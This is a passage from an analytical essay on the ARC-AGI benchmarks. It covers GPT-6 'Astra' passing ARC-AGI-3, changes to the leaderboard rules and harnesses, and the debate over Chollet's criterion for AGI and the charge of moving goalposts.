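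The makers' definition of AGI requires human efficiency as well as human breadth. Efficiency had seemed harder for AI, and the makers had built a benchmark around it. Astra meets the efficiency requirement on these games, so anyone arguing that it isn't AGI now has to rely mostly on the skills the games leave out.

Cost is one reason for caution about Astra's efficiency. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished. But Chollet's 2019 formula includes neither money nor computing, so the cost bears more on Astra's usefulness than on its intelligence.

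The other, more serious reason is that the formula divides by priors as well as experience, while an action count measures only the experience a system gains during the game. A model trained on thousands of similar games would start with much stronger priors than a person, so it could need very few actions without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. The makers looked into this kind of preparation when they tested o3 and Gemini 3, but their post on Astra doesn't discuss how OpenAI trained it. The hidden games are unlike the public ones, which makes preparation harder, but a developer who generated enough varied games might still cover many of the hidden games' mechanics.

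### The verdict on Astra

The Foundation called Astra's results a major milestone and a sudden jump, or "step-function change", in what leading models can do. It wrote that Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalization, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Its reasons were that the games have a narrow scope, a fixed format, deterministic rules and closed goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Under deterministic rules, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and a goal is closed when the designer has decided in advance what counts as winning.

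These differences are real and important. In a deterministic game, one observation often reveals the rule, but a nurse can give two patients the same drug and see different results. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, and nobody can tell her when she has succeeded. ARC-AGI-3's makers list goal-setting as one of the four abilities it measures, but a player, unlike the scientist, only has to discover a goal that someone else has chosen.

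However, these facts are about the games, so they explain why a perfect score leaves open whether a model is AGI but give no reason to think that Astra isn't. Chollet had gone further with o3 by pointing to easy puzzles that it failed. The Foundation didn't name any skill that people can learn and Astra can't, and accordingly it only declined to claim that Astra is AGI, which is weaker than denying it.

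The Foundation could have made a stronger argument from its own results, because Astra didn't solve the games with the Standard harness, which the Foundation requires of an AGI. It didn't, perhaps because the verdict would then have depended on a setup in which a model loses most of its thoughts after each move.

### The rules that changed

Between the launch and Astra's test, the Foundation changed its leaderboard rules in ways that affect how Astra's score compares with earlier ones.

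In April, the Foundation changed the scoring baseline from the second-best player to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. At the time, this added only about half a percentage point to scores. It probably matters more near the top, where a system can now make up for a few slow levels. Under the original rules, Astra would have faced a harder baseline and could not have made up for slow levels. But the Foundation made the change almost five months before Astra's release, after studying nearly a million results on the public games, so there is no sign that it was trying to help a particular company.

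The cost limit seems to have lapsed. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) summarises a launch-day interview in which Knoop described a limit of $10,000 per test run, meant to stop companies from buying a high score with computing power. Each of Astra's 12 runs cost more than $17,000. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Astra's cheapest run with the Provider Adapter, at any effort level, was well over that limit, so a strict reading would have kept the record score off the leaderboard.

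The biggest change was to the ban on harnesses in official scores. After OpenAI's experiment in July, ARC Prize revised its testing policy to allow the two labelled harnesses.

This was less of a reversal than it looks. The original rules already allowed a model to use anything its developer had put behind the customer interface, since the Foundation couldn't inspect it. The benchmark's makers also predicted in their April paper that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models. Their example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into o1. Memory features could easily have followed the same path. If OpenAI had moved them behind its interface first, Astra would presumably have got its high score without a rule change.

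The public can now learn less from a single score. The Foundation wanted its official leaderboard to help people sense how close leading models were to human-level intelligence, but in September it gave the same model two scores more than 35 points apart.

### The scores since September

Other companies soon caught up. These are some of the scores in the ARC Prize table for the second half of 2026:

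| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

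The table doesn't list which harness produced each score. The 99.95% for GPT-6 must come from the Provider Adapter, because Astra never scored above 62.7% with the other harness. The later scores above 95% may well come from provider adapters too.

GPT-5.6 solved over 92% of ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, came close to the 85% target on the puzzles and made almost no progress on the games. By the makers' definition, a system that can't learn games that ordinary people can learn isn't AGI, so GPT-5.6 was a false positive for ARC-AGI-2. Its harness explains part of the gap, but even with its memory restored, it was far from mastering the games. This result is better evidence than any contest entry has provided that passing ARC-AGI-2 isn't enough for general intelligence, because GPT-5.6 can do more than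 grid puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer expose false positives of that kind among the best models. By mid-November, six entries in the table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had scored above 96% on it. It seems much more likely that ARC-AGI-3 now has a high false positive rate among leading models than that three companies built an AGI within eleven weeks of each other. We base this judgment on what else we know about these models, and the benchmark can't confirm it.

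### What OpenAI and others concluded

According to The Next Web, OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The score alone would support that claim only if passing the benchmark were sufficient for AGI, or at least very strong evidence of it. The benchmark's makers deny that passing is sufficient, and they have never quantified how strong the evidence would be. OpenAI could reasonably argue for the claim from everything else its models can do, but ARC-AGI-3 would then be one piece of evidence among many.

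Independent commentators mostly sided with the makers, some of them before any model had scored highly. Yarrow Bouchard wrote in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) that a human-level score on that version wouldn't be evidence of human-level general intelligence and wasn't meant to be. Bouchard compared the benchmark to the word game hangman, which OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't play. Failing at such a simple game is a bad sign, but nobody would call a model an AGI for learning to play it. The comparison is good, but Bouchard's claim about evidence is too strong, because passing the test must be at least slight evidence of general intelligence if failing it is evidence against.

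The Algorithmic Bridge similarly argued in July 2026 that AGI will not exist until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and that it may take longer even then. GPT-6.2 has since met that condition, scoring 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions.

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, repeated the Foundation's caveat and also looked at open-ended work, which the Foundation had not done. He described an experiment in which AI agents tried to do research on their own for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. The agents could review literature, run experiments and write papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments. Their papers were scored "reject" or "strong reject". Buntz doesn't say which models the agents used, so this isn't direct evidence about Astra.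 It is still the right kind of evidence, because it concerns a skill that some people can learn and that has no fixed goal or exact check.

He also noted that Astra came third in a general ranking of models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A model can therefore hold the record on ARC-AGI-3 without being the most capable overall, at least by that firm's measure.

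## The makers' criterion for AGI and the charge of moving goalposts

By mid-November 2026, GPT-6.2 had passed all three versions of ARC-AGI, but the benchmark's makers still hadn't called any model AGI. Their criterion comes from ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3, in which Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes "simply impossible".

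### A claim about every possible task

Chollet's criterion amounts to this:

*No possible task is both easy for regular people and hard for AI.*

The claim is universal, like the makers' definition of AGI, and covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. One exception would therefore refute it, but failing to find one would not prove it.

Kamradt has given a version that is easier to check. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a July 2025 interview in Scientific American, he said we will have AGI when we "can no longer come up with problems" that humans can do and AI can't, which he called an "observational definition". This depends on which tasks people manage to find, rather than which are possible, as in Chollet's version, so Kamradt would announce AGI too early if easy tasks that defeat AI existed but nobody had thought of them.

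Neither version matches the makers' definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn any skill that a human can. Such a system would have no trouble with easy tasks, so it would meet Chollet's criterion. But a machine could also meet the criterion without being an AGI, if it could do everything regular people find easy but could never learn to perform surgery. Read literally, Chollet's sign that AGI has arrived is another condition that is necessary but not sufficient. The makers could reply that hard skills consist of easy ones, so a machine that could do every easy task could learn the hard skills too. That may be true, but a surgeon also has to retain years of training, which no short, easy task tests.

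### Who searches, and what counts as finding nothing

Kamradt described the searchers as the ARC Prize "or humanity in general". Knoop referred only to ARC on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out. According to TBPN Digest, he thought the field could declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test.

If only the Foundation's designers set the tasks, they might run out of ideas before everyone else does, and AGI would then seem to arrive early. They also have a reason to keep coming up with tasks, since the Foundation exists to find such gaps. If anyone may submit a task, neither problem matters much, but the criterion becomes very hard to meet, because many people will be looking for an exception and a single one would show that it hasn't been met.

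The makers haven't said how long designers must search for easy tasks that a model fails. Suppose designers come up with 300 tasks that regular people find easy, and the model can do all of them. If it failed 1% of such tasks, its chance of getting through 300 in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the designers could be fairly confident that it fails fewer than one in a hundred. With 3,000 tasks, they could be as confident that it fails fewer than one in a thousand. This would show that failures are rare among the kinds of task these designers think of, but not that easy tasks that the model fails are impossible to create.

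The criterion also needs a threshold for "easy". Chollet wrote "regular humans", and Kamradt told Scientific American that the average human can do the tasks, yet a game can qualify for ARC-AGI-3 if only two people in ten finish it. The lower this threshold is, the easier it is to find tasks that count as easy for humans but are hard for AI, and the later AI will meet the criterion for AGI.

How hard a task is for AI depends on the software around the model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 in an official test. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 95.35% with a harness called Schema. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. When a game went badly, the team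 also reran it at a higher setting and kept the better score, which raised the result. Even so, whether the games were hard for AI that month depended on whether Schema counted as part of the AI.

Some tasks that are easy for people have little to do with intelligence. A model without hands can't tie a shoelace, for example. The makers presumably mean to exclude such tasks, but then someone has to decide which other failures shouldn't count.

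### The charge and the reply

Critics suspect that the makers can use this criterion to put off recognising AGI forever. When Patel interviewed Chollet in June 2024, he credited Chollet, a sceptic, with committing to a test instead of moving the goalposts, according to a forum post, *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*. AI models have since passed that test and two successors.

One online commenter compares Chollet to someone who says that chess requires general intelligence, switches to Go when a machine wins at chess, and switches again when one wins at Go. The commenter cites the abstract of the 2019 paper, in which Chollet wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", and argues that he implied the first version hadn't really done so when he released harder ones.

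Callum Hackett makes a related complaint in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, arguing that ARC Prize implicitly claims to have designed a benchmark that overcomes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The makers have since conceded that models probably overfitted to the first two versions. Replacing each version when it stops being a good measure is a sensible response, but the replacement becomes a target too, especially with $2 million in prize money attached.

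In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation says its tests should change as AI improves, because they measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which is "definitionally a moving target". The charge of moving goalposts would be fair only if the tests began to require abilities that weren't part of the original goal.

By that standard the makers do fairly well. People can learn to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal, so the makers' definition of AGI covered these skills before ARC-AGI-3 tested them. But the makers now think that passing the test shows less. In 2019 Chollet thought a program that solved ARC at human level might have nearly the range of human cognition, and after o3 he wrote that a pass shows rather little. The commenter is right that this is a retreat, but Chollet changed his view of the test while keeping his idea of AGI.

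Chollet described in advance the limits of what passing ARC-AGI-3 would show. In launch week, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that the games require the ingredients of human intelligence "on a very small scale". A player learns for five or ten minutes, compared with the decades over which a person learns. He called a near-perfect score a step in the right direction, "but you cannot say this is human level". This supports the Foundation's later statement that it had made the caveat clear at the launch.

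Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its headline to the Foundation. It also reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. In September, the Foundation called Astra's results meaningful progress, which was consistent with Chollet's view. But readers who remembered the headline could fairly have felt that the goalposts had moved.

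### When the makers announced each version

The makers can also point out that they announced each new version before a model passed the old one. A pass means 85% on the grid puzzles and a near-perfect score on the games. The table gives the dates, including those on ARC Prize's list of announcements.

| Version | Came out | A leading model had passed by | Lifetime | Makers had announced a successor by |
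|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20 December 2024 | about 5 years | early December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 9 June 2026 | at most 14½ months | 20 December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 3 September 2026 | just over 5 months | 25 March 2026 |

The evidence is weakest for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize said it was coming about two weeks before OpenAI revealed o3's score, and the statement that work on it began in 2022 comes from the post about o3.

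The dates support the makers' defence much better for the later versions. In that same post, the makers disclosed that they had started on a third-generation benchmark, three months before the second came out. ARC Prize held a preview of the games on 17 July 2025, long before any model came near 85% on ARC-AGI-2. On the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, when every leading model scored below 1%, Knoop said that the Foundation had begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. By 17 April the Foundation was looking for an engineer to lead the fourth, according to OnPage News' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026).

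These dates refute the simplest form of the charge, that the makers think up a harder test whenever a model passes. But the makers planned a fourth test before anyone had passed the third, so they had already decided that passing the third wouldn't be enough. That is consistent with their position. It also means that passing any version could not have settled whether AGI had arrived. The answer would depend on whether the makers recognised and admitted that they could no longer create another test.

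### What the shrinking lifetimes show

Each version has lasted less than half as long as the one before it. If AI passes a test on the day it comes out, the test's designers have failed to make a task that is hard for AI. Under Chollet's criterion, lifetimes that shrink towards zero would therefore suggest that the makers are losing the ability to make such tasks.

However, the figures depend on which start and end dates are used. Developers could try three of the games from July 2025, and counting from that preview gives ARC-AGI-3 a lifetime of over 13 months, about the same as ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 may not even be solved yet under the Foundation's stricter condition, that an AGI should succeed with the Standard harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 with 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with its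 provider's adapter.

When ARC-AGI-2 was saturated is also uncertain. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop said the models of November and December 2025 saturated it, but the best score ARC Prize reported that December was 54%. No contest entry passed until a year later.

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that big labs had tried the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and kept their bad results to themselves, according to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*. If he is right, the benchmark did not last five years just because the puzzles were not widely known before the prize.

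Spending by AI companies probably explains part of the trend. Yuli Ban (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes a Fast Company article reporting that Chollet believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. He expected the same to happen to ARC-AGI-3, though with more difficulty and at greater cost. If he is right, a benchmark's short lifetime partly reflects how badly AI companies want to pass it.

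Lukas Donkers, who worked on the games, predicted the opposite. He told Push to Talk in the spring that he doubted a big lab could solve the benchmark with money and computing power, and thought only a system built on completely new principles would saturate it. A big lab saturated it within months. It is harder to tell whether Donkers was also wrong about the kind of system required, because outsiders know little about how Astra works, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

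Since the criterion is about creating tasks, the effort of creating them may be better evidence than how long they last. Chollet made ARC-AGI-1 by himself. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired eleven game developers, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that thinking up new games was often harder than programming them. This doesn't necessarily mean that it is getting harder to create tasks AI can't solve, because much of the effort went into making the games interactive, unlike each other and unlike existing video games, which would have been no easier with weaker AI. The games were also still very hard for AI, with the best models scoring under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, lower than the scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-2.

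The makers were therefore nowhere near meeting their own criterion in March 2026. Nobody can say that with confidence today, because leading models with their own memory features have now passed all three versions, and the makers have no published test that those models fail under those conditions. The lack of such a test may only reflect how slowly the makers work. ARC-AGI-3 took at least 15 months to make and about five to beat. When tests take longer to build than to pass, their makers will often have no unbeaten test available, even if many easy tasks still defeat AI.

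### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

The fourth version should come out in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one.

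These abilities are hard to combine with the makers' usual rule of using tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Kamradt said ARC-AGI was the only benchmark to do this, and contrasted it with benchmarks that test "PhD++" skills (quoted in Willison, 2025). Few people have ever had a new scientific idea. If most people can't do the tasks in ARC-AGI-4 either, a model that fails it could still be as intelligent as most people.

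Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a test of AI self-improvement. About 60 AI researchers wrote its 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model. Each task comes with a working solution, and the AI is scored on how much of the gap between that solution and a perfect result it closes. If the original solves 11% of problems and the AI raises this to 74%, it has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 came first with an average of only 29.7%, but an ordinary person would presumably score close to zero. Because the tasks are even harder for ordinary people than for AI, low scores on them can't show that AGI is absent in Chollet's sense.

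The makers haven't yet explained how they will deal with this. The Foundation didn't say in its September post whether regular people would have to be able to solve the new tasks, and Faisal's account of the December plans doesn't cover it. But Kamradt told Scientific American in 2025 that the Foundation requires its benchmarks to be solvable by humans. If that rule still holds, the makers could apply it in two obvious ways.

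ARC-AGI's designers could test small inventions, such as making up a game for a bored child or fixing a broken zip with a paper clip. A test could give players a few simple parts and a problem that no familiar use of those parts will solve. Ordinary people invent things all the time, so the tasks would stay easy for humans, and failure would remain good evidence against AGI. Scoring would be difficult, though. If the designers decide in advance which solutions count, the test will have the same kind of closed goals that made ARC-AGI-3 too narrow, and if they don't, someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good.

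Or the makers could compare AI with humanity as a whole. ARC Prize already does something like this on its website, where it says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". On the strict reading of their definition, a system isn't AGI if it can't learn a skill that only a few people can learn. But that failure wouldn't count against the system under Chollet's criterion, which is about regular humans.

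That comparison is also getting less favourable to people. Faisal reports that the organisers themselves pointed to two recent proofs. OpenAI's is about the equations that describe how fluids move under an outside force, and the other, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, is of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The organisers regard both as AI working exhaustively through problems that people had already stated exactly. Solving a stated problem does differ from finding a new one worth solving. But almost nobody could have produced either proof, so it would be strange to use invention as the ability that separates these systems from regular humans.

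The makers may have chosen to test invention because they could no longer find easy tasks that leading models fail. In that case, AGI may have arrived by Chollet's criterion, and a harder test would obscure this. But they may have chosen it because they think invention matters more than puzzles, which would not be evidence that AGI has arrived. The makers could clarify their reason by publishing what happened when they looked for easier tasks, including the candidates that AI solved.

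### An exam with ten parts

Other researchers avoid an open-ended search by fixing the standard beforehand. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of how human mental abilities are organised.

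The list has ten domains, worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system takes a set of narrower tests in each domain, and the results add up to a score out of 100. In October 2025, Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27 and GPT-5 a score of 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. These scores predate all the models that have passed ARC-AGI-3.

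Puzzles like ARC's mostly test on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect solver would earn only roughly 10 points for it on this scheme. That fits the makers' view that passing isn't enough. The scheme also shows where a system falls short, whereas a residual gap does so only once someone finds the right task. Because the list of domains is fixed, it avoids the charge of moving goalposts, but it also tells developers what to train for. Several domains give points for stored knowledge, which ARC's makers deliberately leave out. The list also comes from studying how abilities vary among people, so it could omit an ability that everyone has but a machine lacks.

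### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In October 2026, EconoTimes pointed out that Astra's puzzle scores do not show whether it meets this standard. OpenAI had not published a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless ended the launch of Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, takes this as a claim about how people may look back on the moment, not that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed. He didn't think the public evidence showed that Astra was better than people at most valuable work.

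Under OpenAI's definition, solving ARC isn't even necessary for AGI. The definition requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work," and a company could achieve that by training a system for one job after another, even if the system still couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. ARC's makers reject the definition for that reason. One advantage of the definition over any benchmark is that work done well still counts even if the system was trained specially for it.

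The economic standard moves as well. In 1940 "computer" was a job title for someone who did calculations by hand. Machines have since taken over all of that work, and hardly anyone would now count it as valuable work that people do. As AI makes more kinds of work cheap, people will move to whatever it still does badly, and an AI company's systems will have to outperform them at that work too.
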